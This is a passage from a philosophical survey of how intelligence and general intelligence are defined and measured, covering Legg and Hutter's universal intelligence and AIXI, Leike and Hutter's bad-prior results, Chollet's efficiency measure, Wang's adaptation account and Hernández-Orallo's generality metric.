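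If intelligence is whatever enables an agent to succeed in its niche, every surviving species seems to have it. Oldenburg and colleagues accept that the concept then explains nothing, because it no longer distinguishes some species from others. Chen raises a similar objection to defining intelligence as adaptation. Some viruses can infect several host species, and tardigrades (microscopic animals) survive freezing and extreme pressure, but people do not usually call either intelligent.

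Oldenburg and colleagues respond that researchers could replace the question of how intelligent a system is with questions about how dangerous it is to other agents, how efficient it is given its environment and its own features, or how innovative it is compared with others. These questions are useful, and they can have different answers for different groups of agents. But Oldenburg and colleagues largely give up on intelligence as a concept, so their response does little for anyone who wants to define it as competence in a situation.

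Pluralists can give a better answer by counting only some kinds of adaptation. Like Pavese, they can require behavior that is goal-directed and flexible. This excludes a tardigrade that survives freezing through the makeup of its body. The desert ant qualifies because it gets home from new places and adjusts its search to the length of its trip. So does the jumping spider, another of Chen's examples, which varies its movements to suit its prey. Chen thinks people credit such spiders with little or no intelligence, but people may be wrong about this. Fabre's wasps would differ from one another, since those that abandoned the routine coped with a change that the rest could not handle.

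Pluralists who accept this answer can no longer say that different forms of intelligence have nothing in common, because the requirement is the same in every niche. They can still deny that there is a single scale, because we have no way to say how many new routes home are worth one new kind of prey. They also have to decide how much variation an agent should be able to handle. Nobody expects the ant to allow for being carried, but it is hard to say why this falls outside its task when a change in the wind does not.

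### Comparing agents that perceive different worlds

*P* (Gamez, 2025) proposes a measure intended to put humans, animals and AI systems on a single ratio scale, which would allow statements such as "this agent is twice as intelligent as that one". Gamez's earlier paper, *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, explains why this is difficult with the example of a small robot, a dog and a person in the same room. The robot detects only the distances to objects at its own height. The dog has a three-dimensional map of smells but sees few colours, while the person sees many colours and recognises a pattern on the wall as a map. It would be unfair to test the person on smells or the dog on colours it cannot see.

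Gamez therefore tests how well each agent predicts its own future internal states, such as the readings of its sensors. The agent assigns probabilities to the possible states, and these are compared with the actual probabilities. Scores range from 0 for a complete mismatch to 1 for a perfect match. If a light always turns green, an agent that predicts green with certainty scores 1, while an agent that gives red and green equal chances scores about 0.46. The measure adds up these scores over all the states of the environment that the agent can tell apart, and weights complex predictions more heavily than simple ones.

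To combine several environments, Gamez adds the scores and multiplies the total by

K(all environments together) / sum of K(each environment separately)

where K is the length of the shortest program that describes something. Nobody can calculate K exactly, but compression software gives an estimate. For two nearly identical environments the fraction is about a half, so the agent doesn't get credit twice for the same ability. For two very different environments it is close to 1.

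Measuring intelligence by prediction separates it from physical strength. If two agents work out the same plan for moving a heavy rock but only one is strong enough to carry it out, Gamez considers them equally intelligent. This is an advantage over measures that count only success, but it departs from both definitions of intelligence as appropriate action, since an agent could predict everything correctly without acting on its predictions.

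The measure also does not entirely remove the differences between perceived worlds. An agent with more sensors has more states to predict, so it can get a higher total. Someone also has to decide which states inside a brain or computer count as internal states and which count as predictions, and Gamez acknowledges that this choice depends on the observer. So far the experiments have involved an agent in a virtual maze and, in Gamez's 2025 paper, an agent that predicts time-series data, but not a person and a dog.

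Chen sees a further problem with any such total, which is that nobody can list all the "umwelts" it should cover. Some researchers use this word for the world as a particular agent perceives it, and performance varies between umwelts, as when a good history teacher cannot answer questions about physics. Chen quotes Gamez's view that a single value for intelligence requires adding the results over all umwelts, but any actual total will come from a sample, which may not represent the situations an agent will face. In the earlier paper, Gamez accepts that a score is always relative to the environments tested, and would change if the agent turned out to predict well in a new one.

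## Strong intelligence as a mathematical definition

Any total score for intelligence depends on which environments it covers and how much each of them counts. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to settle both questions with mathematics. Their measure, which they set out in *Universal Intelligence*, covers every environment that a computer program can describe, and the length of the program determines how much the environment counts. This is the most exact attempt so far to define intelligence over all environments, and researchers still use it. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, rely on it to explain what they mean by human-level and superhuman AI, though they say that they don't apply it literally. (Legg and Hutter are among the colleagues.)

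### The measure term by term

An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends a perception, which consists of an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up in a toss of two 50-cent coins. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is both coins, or one dollar, if the guess is correct and zero otherwise.

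An agent, written π, is a rule that gives the probability of each action after any history of actions and perceptions. An environment, written μ, is a rule that gives the probability of each perception after any history. Both definitions leave out internal workings, so π could describe a program or a person pressing keys.

Legg and Hutter use rewards in place of goals, much as an animal trainer uses treats. Building a goal into each agent would have limited it to that one goal, and requiring agents to understand instructions would have excluded animals such as dogs. With rewards, an examiner who wants to test an agent at chess needs only an environment that rewards winning.

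Which of two agents has the higher total reward can depend on when we stop counting. Suppose one agent receives 0.9 per turn from the start, while another explores for 80 turns at an average of 0.2 and then receives 1 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent has 90 and the second has 36. After 1,000 turns the first has 900 and the second has 936. Legg and Hutter avoid choosing a cut-off by allowing only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1. Such an environment has to give smaller and smaller rewards over time, so the environment itself determines how much later rewards count relative to earlier ones. The value V(π, μ) is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ, and is always between 0 and 1.

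The measure includes every computable environment, meaning those whose probabilities a program could calculate, given unlimited time and memory. These environments can involve chance, because a program can calculate the odds of a coin toss even though it can't predict the result. Legg and Hutter leave out incomputable environments because nobody could use a computer to test an agent in them, and most would have no pattern to learn. They also point out that no known law of physics is incomputable in this sense.

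There are infinitely many computable environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter weight each one by its complexity K(μ), the length in bits of its shortest program, which Gamez's measure also uses. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity, because a short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity. The weight is 2^(−K(μ)), so each extra bit halves it. The universal intelligence of an agent is the weighted sum of its values:

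Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ

### Why simple environments count for more

The weights come from Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. If an IQ test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10. But the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces 2, 4, 6 and 8 for the first four values of k, and its fifth value is 58. People answer 10 because adding 2 each time is a simpler pattern. Legg and Hutter want their measure to reward agents that reason this way, at least on average.

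"On average" matters because good reasoning can fail, as it did for the man killed by the cargo door. In Legg and Hutter's example, a questioner points to twenty 10-dollar notes in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets each note by answering yes, but the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. By then any sensible player is answering yes every time. Legg and Hutter think yes is still the intelligent answer, even though a less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive.

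The measure therefore combines two of the readings of "appropriate action". V measures only success, so the dim player scores higher in this environment. But an environment that always rewards "yes" has a shorter description than one with an exception at the thirteenth note, so the measure gives it more weight, and the reasonable player scores higher overall.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses judging decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as the reason for the weights. The number sequence partly supports this criticism. It shows that people who write and take IQ tests prefer simple patterns, but their preference is not evidence that simple environments are more common or that success in them is a better sign of intelligence.

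### A weighted average

Suppose there are only three environments, and compare a specialist with an agent that performs evenly.

| Environment | K | Weight | Specialist's value | Even performer's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 | 1/8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The specialist scores 0.9/4 + 0.1/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.241, and the even performer scores 0.5/4 + 0.5/8 + 0.5/32 = 0.203. The specialist scores higher even though it does badly in two of the three environments.

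The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so K depends on the choice of a "reference machine", the universal computer that runs the programs. A different machine might describe B in 2 bits and A in 3. The specialist would then score 0.9/8 + 0.1/4 + 0.1/32 = 0.141 and the even performer would still score 0.203, so the specialist would now lose even though neither agent has changed.

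Legg and Hutter knew about this problem. Any universal computer can run another's programs if it first loads a translator, so changing machines adds at most a fixed number of bits to any program. But each added bit halves an environment's weight, and in the example one bit was enough to reverse the ranking. They expected the choice between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents, but did not prove it.

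Specialists usually do badly on the measure because most have learned something complicated. Legg and Hutter give the example of Deep Blue, which would get an excellent value for chess and low values almost everywhere else. Describing chess takes many bits, so success at it adds very little to Deep Blue's score. They argue that Deep Blue would score lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action. This program can exploit simple patterns in a great many environments.

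The crude program has limits. Suppose that on a playground slide, resting at the bottom gives a small reward each turn, climbing gives none, and sliding down gives a large one. Climbing and then sliding gives more than five times the reward of resting for two turns. An agent that looks only one turn ahead will still mostly rest, while one that looks two turns ahead will climb. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so its universal intelligence is higher.

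The measure therefore ranks agents by their average success across all environments, whereas the strong definition requires success in every situation. An agent could fail completely in an environment with a complexity of 50 bits and lose at most 2⁻⁵⁰ of a point, less than a million-billionth. It could fail in infinitely many complex environments and still score close to the maximum. Under the strong definition, an agent that reliably fails in even one situation is not intelligent.

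### How AIXI chooses an action

Hutter defined AIXI, the agent with the highest possible score, before he and Legg published the measure. They derived the measure from a ranking of agents that Hutter had designed to match AIXI's equations, so AIXI's top score is not independent evidence that it is intelligent.

AIXI gives every computable environment μ a prior weight of 2^(−K(μ)), which is its degree of belief in that environment before any evidence. After each turn, it multiplies each environment's weight by the probability that environment assigned to what just happened. For each available action, it then considers every possible future, assuming that it will keep choosing in the same way, and averages the total rewards using the current weights. It takes the action with the highest average.

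Suppose there are only two possible environments and two levers. In the first environment, with K = 2, the left lever gives a reward of 1 and the right lever gives none. In the second, with K = 3, the rewards are reversed. The weights are 1/4 and 1/8, so the first environment is twice as probable as the second, and AIXI pulls the left lever. If that gives no reward, the first environment's weight falls to zero and AIXI pulls the right lever from then on. The real AIXI would also have to consider infinitely many other environments, including one where the left lever starts giving a reward on the tenth pull.

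Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, state the definition more compactly by combining all the environments into one mixture, ξ = Σ w(μ) · μ, where w(μ) is the prior weight of environment μ. An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in ξ. AIXI is any agent that maximizes this reward, so it is optimal on this measure by definition.

This makes AIXI the best choice for an agent that does not know which environment it is in, but it doesn't guarantee success in any particular one. Genewein and colleagues point out that a more specialised algorithm may beat AIXI on a given set of tests, and that AIXI is sure to do better only as the set broadens towards all computable tasks. They also note that AIXI is a learning algorithm, so comparing it with a trained language model is unfair unless AIXI gets the same training data.

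The definition does not need rewards. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces them with a utility function, which assigns a value to whole histories. AIXI can then pursue many goals that no sum of rewards can express. The function has to be continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make little difference to the value. Otherwise, there may be no best way to act.

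No computer can run AIXI, because it needs exact values of K. To find the shortest program that produces something, one would have to try all the shorter ones, and some of those run forever. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify the programs that do. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as only "limit-computable", meaning that a program could make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer, but nobody could be sure when it had settled.

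Even if K were known, the planning would be infeasible. With only two actions and two perceptions, the next 20 turns can go in 4²⁰ ways, more than a trillion. Researchers have built computable approximations, but these have to cut both calculations short.

Computable agents can in principle come as close to AIXI's score as anyone likes. Leike and Hutter prove this with a program that looks up AIXI's actions for the first k turns in a stored table and then acts arbitrarily. If k is large enough, the later rewards hardly affect the score. No general method could fill in the table, so the proof doesn't show how to build such a program. The program relies on a lookup table, as Block's machine does. Legg and Hutter would call such a machine intelligent, since they don't care whether an agent works by a clever algorithm or by "an unfeasibly gigantic look-up table".

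### Bad priors

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's introduction to the theory, claims there are strong arguments that AIXI is "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible". Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper shows that this claim depends heavily on the word "unbiased", because AIXI's prior depends on the reference machine, and some machines give it a very bad prior.

The problem is less serious for an agent that only predicts. With the same kind of prior, it makes a limited number of mistakes when predicting a computable sequence of zeros and ones, and changing the machine changes that limit by a constant. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) points out that this constant can be arbitrarily large, but the predictor can keep correcting itself as it sees more of the sequence. An agent that acts sees only the results of its own actions, and a bad prior can stop it from ever trying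 anything better.

Leike and Hutter's main example is the "dogmatic prior". Suppose the left lever gives a reward of 0.3 every time. The right lever either gives a reward of 1 every time or sends the agent to "hell", where it never gets any reward again. If the agent starts out 99% sure that the right lever leads to hell, its expected reward per turn is about 0.01 for the right lever and 0.3 for the left, so it pulls the left. Both hypotheses predicted the reward it gets, so it learns nothing about the right lever, and the same calculation applies on every later turn.

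Their theorem generalises this: for any computable way of behaving, however foolish, and any small number ε, there is a prior under which AIXI behaves that way for as long as it expects more than ε in reward. The proof adds an environment that acts normally while the agent conforms but sends the agent to hell as soon as it deviates. This environment gets 1/ε times as much weight as everything else together, or 100 times as much when ε = 0.01.

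A dogmatic prior can make AIXI follow a rule that predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, which earns an average of 1/3, although guessing at random would earn 1/2. AIXI does succeed at prediction if it maximizes only its next reward, because the prospect of low rewards later cannot then deter it. The choice of machine can also bring AIXI's score arbitrarily close to the lowest possible on a version of the measure that uses a different machine. With another choice, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as AIXI.

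The "indifference prior" applies to agents with a fixed lifetime. Its reference machine uses a random key to scramble the agent's actions before they reach the environment. For every key that makes an action helpful, there are others that make it harmful. Averaging over all the keys cancels the difference, so every way of behaving is equally good for the agent's whole life. Leike's later *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops a computable version of AIXI from acting at all.

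Leike and Hutter agree that such machines are unnatural choices, but there is no accepted account of what makes a machine natural. Markus Müller tried weighting machines by how easily they could simulate one another, but this failed because the weights never converge. Another idea is to require short translators to and from some standard machine. This leaves the choice of standard open and may exclude little. By Leike and Hutter's estimates, a dogmatic machine with ε = 0.01 needs at most 7 extra bits to run the standard machine's programs. The extra length the standard machine needs to run the dogmatic machine's programs depends largely on how complicated the dogma is, and "do nothing" is simple. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* concludes that any class of machines suitable for induction must not be able to assign arbitrary weights. This condition is useful, but many machines may meet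 it.

These results show only that some reference machines are disastrous. AIXI might never show this kind of dogmatism on a machine based on a standard programming language. But the claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent is incomplete until someone specifies the machine, and the mathematics so far gives no reason to prefer one machine over another.

### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Hutter and others had also claimed that AIXI is optimal in senses that don't seem to depend on the machine. One is Pareto optimality, which means that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. AIXI has this property, but Leike and Hutter prove that every agent does, even one that does nothing. If a second agent does better than the first in some environment, the two must act differently at some point. There is a computable environment that leads up to that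 point, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the first agent's action and 0 forever for any other. The second agent does worse in that environment.

A more demanding standard requires an agent to eventually act optimally in whatever environment it is in. *Universal Intelligence* reported a proof that AIXI does this wherever a general agent can, including in many standard kinds of learning problem. Leike and Hutter reply that the theorem does not apply to the class of all computable environments, because no agent can meet the standard throughout that class. They also show that in some of the narrower kinds of problem, such as choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown odds, a dogmatic prior can still keep AIXI on a bad machine forever.

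AIXI learns to predict how well its own behavior will turn out, but it may learn nothing about the alternatives, because it has no need to try them. Deliberate exploration helps. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts for a while as if that environment were the real one. The agent BayesExp also explores, and its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever the reference machine.

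Even this is a doubtful standard of intelligence. BayesExp has to try actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into a trap, where all its actions are optimal because none of them makes any difference. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a "relative theory" that may still serve as a gold standard for AI, and they leave open what a good criterion for generally intelligent agents would be.

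### Whether the measure confuses intelligence with power

The informal idea behind the formula faces a different objection. In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) described a conversation in which he defined intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. The other person asked whether that made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel accepted the criticism and added that by this definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived.

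Patel thinks power comes mainly from authority and trust, which get large numbers of people to cooperate. Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate, not because his brain is the best optimiser on Earth. Skill with abstract ideas often brings no power. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine and died in poverty.

One reply is that Legg and Hutter's measure places every agent in the same environments. Each agent starts with an empty history and the same available actions. If an environment contains a presidency, every agent placed in it gets the same presidency or the same chance to win it. Comparing Stalin with Trevithick would mean testing each man in the Kremlin with Stalin's powers and in a Cornish workshop with Trevithick's tools. Stalin gets no credit for his office because it is part of the environment,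 μ, and not the agent, π.

The measure also gives every agent in an environment the same goal, because the rewards come from the environment. Patel's phrase "your goals" lets goals differ between agents, as does the psychologist Robert Sternberg's definition in Legg and Hutter's collection, which refers to achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life". By such a definition, a hermit who wants only a quiet life and gets it might count as more intelligent than a scientist who fails to cure cancer. The version of AIXI with utility functions could bring this problem back, unless the agents being compared have the same function.

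So the reply deals with the examples of Trump and Stalin, but only for the formal measure. Because nobody can put two politicians through the same lives, anyone who judges intelligence by what people have achieved has to estimate how much of that achievement came from their position. The confusion Patel describes can easily return in that estimate.

The reply also leaves some of what Patel would call power in the measure. Stalin was good at acquiring his office, and his skill at judging rivals and forming alliances would carry over to any environment that contained other people. The measure counts such skills as intelligence, which seems right because they involve predicting how people will behave. One reader of Patel's essay made a related point by asking whether Trump would be more effective with ten more IQ points, and whether someone with an IQ of 70 could become president. Intelligence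 can be one cause of power without being the same thing. The measure might even undervalue political skill, because an environment with a realistic human society in it probably takes a very long program to describe and so has very little weight.

The reply is weakest for resources that belong to the agent itself. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025) notes that a system's score depends on its hardware as well as its algorithm. A chess program with one minute per move will usually play better on a faster computer, so a company can raise its system's score by buying more chips. Legg and Hutter accept this. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller.

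Others would discount the resources an agent has. The inventor Ray Kurzweil defines intelligence as the ability to use limited resources optimally to achieve goals, so owning a faster computer would not in itself count as greater intelligence. McCarthy's definition, "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", excludes muscles and money but still includes the computer. Legg and Hutter's measure includes and excludes roughly the same things as McCarthy's. It separates intelligence from wealth and political office only while these remain outside the agent. If someone treats Stalin and the Soviet state as a single agent, as Barack and Jaegle's idea of an agent-in-context might allow, the state's power counts towards the score.

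## Definitions that make generality a matter of degree

Many researchers prefer a definition between Legg and Hutter's measure, which covers every computable environment, and one that requires competence in only one kind of situation. Under such a definition, an agent can be more or less general. These researchers disagree about how wide the range of situations should be, and about whether an intelligent agent must already be competent across that range or only be able to become competent.

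### Doing tasks and learning them

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, arrange definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) on a map with two axes. One axis separates systems that can already do tasks from systems that can learn to do them. The other is scope, which may be anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is a definition based on doing tasks, with the narrowest of the four scopes. Legg and Hutter's measure is also based on doing tasks, but its scope is anything computable. The four scopes don't form a strict order, because there are important tasks no human can do and unimportant ones that humans can.

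A definition that counts what someone can already do can rank two people in the opposite order from one that counts what they can learn. Suppose one woman speaks five languages but can't learn any more, while another speaks one and learns a new one every three months. The first can do more today, but the second catches up after a year and overtakes her three months later.

Goldfeder and colleagues favour learning. They also require a definition to be feasible, internally consistent and assessable, and they think Legg and Hutter's is not feasible. They argue that an agent would have to divide finite energy among infinitely many tasks, so the energy for each would approach zero. This is true if every task gets an equal share. But the agent could spend half its energy on the first task, a quarter on the second, an eighth on the third and so on, so that every task gets some energy, though most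 get almost none. The objection is a good one against the goal of strong performance everywhere, but weaker against Legg and Hutter's measure, which also scores agents that do badly in most environments.

Their own proposal is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI). A system has SAI if it can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure SAI by how quickly the system acquires new skills. Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the AI researcher Yann LeCun, present this as a case for specialisation, and say that the AI that folds proteins should not be the one that folds laundry. The definition seems to require generality, though, since a system with SAI must be able to learn anything people can do, including folding laundry. The definition is consistent with specialisation if one learner can produce separate specialists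 for proteins and laundry, but that learner would have a wider range than most of the definitions on the map require.

Goldfeder and colleagues leave the definition of "useful" to other work. A system may learn some useful tasks quickly and others slowly, so its score will depend on which tasks someone chooses.

Learning speed is also easy to inflate. A system that already plays draughts will probably learn chess sooner than one that has never played a board game, and almost any learning program finishes sooner on a faster computer. Chollet's definition, which Goldfeder and colleagues consider the closest to their own, explicitly accounts for head starts such as knowing draughts.

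### Efficiency in acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet argues that skill is good evidence of intelligence in people but not in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong human player must have learned it using abilities that are also useful for other things. Engineers can give a machine skill without such abilities, either by building in knowledge or by supplying unlimited training data. A program could store millions of situations from a video game, with a good action for each, and respond to a new situation with the action stored for the most similar one. With enough data it would play well but be useless for anything else.

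Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a scope of tasks, taking into account its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty. He measures each of these three relative to the length of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Priors (P) are the share of that program that the system's initial state already supplies. Experience (E) is the relevant new information the system receives in training. Generalisation difficulty (GD) is the share of the program that is still missing given both the initial system and the simplest program that performs perfectly in training.

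Suppose the task is to label points on a line as true or false, and the training data labels −0.75 false and 0.15 true. "True if x is above 0" is one of the simplest rules that fit. It mislabels the test point −0.1 if the correct label is "true". A longer program that stores both training points and copies the label of the nearer one gets −0.1 right. Neither program would do better on every possible test, but the example shows why Chollet doesn't expect the shortest summary of past data to be enough for handling future cases.

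If a system learns to solve a task, the task adds roughly this much to its intelligence:

ω · θ · GD / (P + E)

Here θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value someone places on solving it. The full measure averages over possible courses of training and over all tasks in the scope.

Suppose two systems each start with P = 0.2 and learn to solve a task with GD = 0.6. The first learns what it needs in ten lessons, so E = 0.3. The second needs ninety more lessons on the same material, which is partly new to it each time, so E = 0.8. The first scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.3) = 1.2 and the second scores 0.6/(0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6, each multiplied by ωθ, so the first is twice as intelligent on this task.

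The formula also scores lookup tables at or near zero, though both of the original definitions count them as intelligent. A noughts-and-crosses program that stores a good move for every position already contains the solution, so GD is zero and so is the program's score. Block's machine would score close to zero for the same reason. Chollet says the only intelligence in a program of ready-made answers is that of the engineer who wrote it.

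In exchange, the measure leaves out what a system can already do. A surgeon's thirty years of practice don't count, and a desert ant's path integration counts for little if it is mostly inborn. Hand's distinction between aptitude and competence applies here. A hospital choosing a trainee needs to know the candidates' aptitude, or how well they learn, while competence at operating is what matters to a patient choosing a surgeon.

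Chollet treats generality as a spectrum. A program that can tell cats from dogs in new photographs shows local generalisation, a robot that can make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen shows broad generalisation, and a system that can handle entirely new kinds of task shows extreme generalisation. He reserves the word "generality" for extreme generalisation across the range of human tasks, and admits that even this is general only in a limited sense. He rejects universal intelligence as a goal because he thinks that any measure needs a scope and that the value of one scope over another is subjective.

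Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on shortest programs, as Legg and Hutter's weights do. *Towards A Measure Of General Machine Intelligence* (2021) builds on Chollet's definition and proposes a computable score called the g-index.

### Adapting without enough knowledge or time

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, the computer scientist Pei Wang also puts learning before skill, but sets no particular scope. Wang defines intelligence as the capacity of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment with insufficient knowledge and resources. Such a system is finite, so its speed and memory are limited. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, so its tasks can have any content as long as they come in a form it can take in.

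Wang counts an attempt to adapt as adaptation whether or not it succeeds. A farmer who plants according to thirty years of rainfall is adapting, even if this year's drought ruins the crop. Of the three readings of "appropriate", Wang's definition uses the one that requires action to be reasonable given the agent's experience.

The openness condition makes the definition nearly as broad as strong intelligence. The definition also sets the minimum that strong intelligence needs if "appropriate" means "reasonable". The clock flown to Australia does all it can with what it perceives, but it isn't intelligent because it doesn't adapt. Wang allows for degrees above this minimum, since one system can adapt more efficiently than another or acquire knowledge in more forms.

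But if "appropriate" means "successful", Wang's definition differs from the strong one. Wang contrasts intelligence with fixed abilities, such as instinct in animals or ordinary computation in machines. An agent that had enough knowledge and time for every task from the start would act successfully in every situation without needing to adapt, so according to Wang it would not be intelligent. Wang criticises AIXI partly because it assumes unlimited computing resources.

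Crosby and Shevlin (2020), in *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, accept much of Wang's account but think that success at tasks should count for slightly more. They describe two kinds of agent that Wang's definition may leave out. "Resilient Experts" have so much knowledge and so many backup methods that they rarely run short. Bees, for example, can navigate by landmarks, the sun's position, polarised light when the sky is overcast, and a record of their own movements. "Fragile Geniuses" do something impressive but cope badly with uncertainty, like a composer who writes dazzling symphonies but can't reliably get food, clothes or the materials to compose with.

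Wang could reply that the definition concerns a system's overall situation, not each task, and that bees have problems besides navigation. Crosby and Shevlin anticipate this and imagine an expert with ample knowledge and resources in every domain. They would still call it intelligent, and it would be odd to call people unintelligent because they always knew what to do. But Block's machine also always produces a suitable response, so success alone can't be what makes the expert intelligent. Crosby and Shevlin stress that an expert's resilience is a hard-won achievement, which suggests that how an agent acquired its competence also matters.

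The composer is a more difficult case for Wang. No fixed procedure produces a great symphony, so the composer presumably copes with insufficient knowledge while composing, but does so almost nowhere else. Calling the composer intelligent for this reason comes close to Ryle's view that intelligence belongs to particular activities.

### Generality up to a level of difficulty

The composer succeeds at something very difficult and fails at things most people find easy. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, treat this pattern as a lack of generality. They argue that any agent with limited resources has limited capability, so a fully general agent is one that can do all tasks up to some level of difficulty. Such an agent need not be very capable, since an assistant that could do every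 simple task and no hard ones would be fully general.

To calculate generality, let ψ(h) be the proportion of tasks of difficulty h that an agent solves. The agent's capability, Ψ, is the area under this curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A second quantity, M, gives more weight to success at difficult tasks:

M = ∫ h · ψ(h) dh

The spread is S = √(2M − Ψ²), and generality is 1/S. A smaller spread means the agent's successes are more concentrated among the easier tasks.

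Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10, with equally many tasks at every level. Three agents each solve half of the tasks.

| Tasks solved | Capability Ψ | M | Spread S | Generality 1/S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks up to difficulty 5, none above | 5 | 12.5 | 0 | infinite |
| Half of the tasks at every level | 5 | 25 | 5 | 0.2 |
| No tasks up to difficulty 5, all above | 5 | 37.5 | 7.1 | 0.14 |

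An average score would not distinguish these agents. The one that solves half of the tasks at every level may be a specialist that has mastered half of the test's subjects and knows nothing about the rest. The measure detects this without anyone having to divide the test into subjects, which is useful because the same agent can look broad or narrow depending on the division. A fully general agent is also more predictable, because if it can solve one task, it can solve every easier one.

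Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the measure to 48 people and 12 computer programs that had to complete series of letters. Two programs based on arithmetic progressions were highly capable but less general than most of the people. They solved some difficult series of the kind they were built for, but failed on simple series with other patterns. In a maze test with 496 people, the correlation between capability and a normalised version of generality was only 0.03, so the best solvers were not noticeably more specialised than the rest.

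Both results concern only one kind of puzzle. An agent could have infinite generality on letter series and still be unable to do a simple task such as boiling an egg, so the range of tasks has to be specified separately. The result also depends on how difficulty is measured. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that sort iris flowers into three species. When they rated a flower as difficult if most of the flowers similar to it belonged to other species, the most general program was a type of decision tree. When they rated difficulty by the number of questions needed to identify the flower, the most general program was of an entirely different type.

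### Why there may be no single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that choices like these are unavoidable and have no uniquely correct answer. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Expressing this as one number requires dividing goals and environments into types, weighting each type, and combining the results. If one model puts a system's general intelligence at 3.56, another about equally plausible model will give a very different figure. They conclude that general intelligence varies along a huge number of dimensions and is not a single quantity.

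Taking human abilities as the standard would fix the weights, but choosing humans and not apes would itself need a justification. Legg and Hutter's weights don't depend on human abilities, but they do depend on the choice of reference machine, so they don't remove the arbitrariness either.

The argument still allows many comparisons. Chilson and Schwitzgebel say that chess machines are narrower than people by almost any plausible standard. A single number would also lose less information if an agent's abilities tended to rise and fall together. They think such correlations are often weak, but this is an empirical claim that could be true of machines without being true of people.

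Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that if intelligence has many dimensions, an isolated error reveals only a blind spot. For example, researchers can alter a photograph so slightly that people see no difference, yet an image-recognition program mislabels it. Critics have taken such errors as proof that the program never understood what it was labelling. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reply that these critics are probably assuming a single scale of intelligence, on which a mistake that no human would make puts the program far below humans. People have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. By the same reasoning, a program's high score on an IQ test is not evidence of broad ability.

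This conclusion does not apply to strong intelligence, because a single reliable failure shows that a program lacks it. Even for general intelligence, the conclusion covers only isolated errors, and a program with enough blind spots has a narrow range. Hernández-Orallo's measure penalises failures at easy tasks, but the altered photographs are easy only for people. The errors therefore reduce the program's generality considerably if a task counts as easy when most people can do it, but they may hardly matter if it counts as easy when most image-recognition programs can.

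### Whether a limited range counts as general

Goldfeder and colleagues reject most definitions of AGI as inconsistent, because those definitions claim generality but cover only a limited range, such as what humans can do. They call Chollet's phrase "general in a limited sense" a contradiction in terms. They also reject definitions with an unlimited range as infeasible. No definition of generality could satisfy both requirements. This may be a reason to give up the word "general", as they recommend, but it is not a fault in any particular definition.

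In everyday use, "general" usually means covering a wide range, not an unlimited one. A general hospital, for example, treats many kinds of illness. The word is comparative, like "tall", and the definitions in this section use it that way. It therefore means little until someone states the range, since even a pocket calculator is general within arithmetic. How wide the range has to be is a matter of convention, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel say only that it must be "broad enough".

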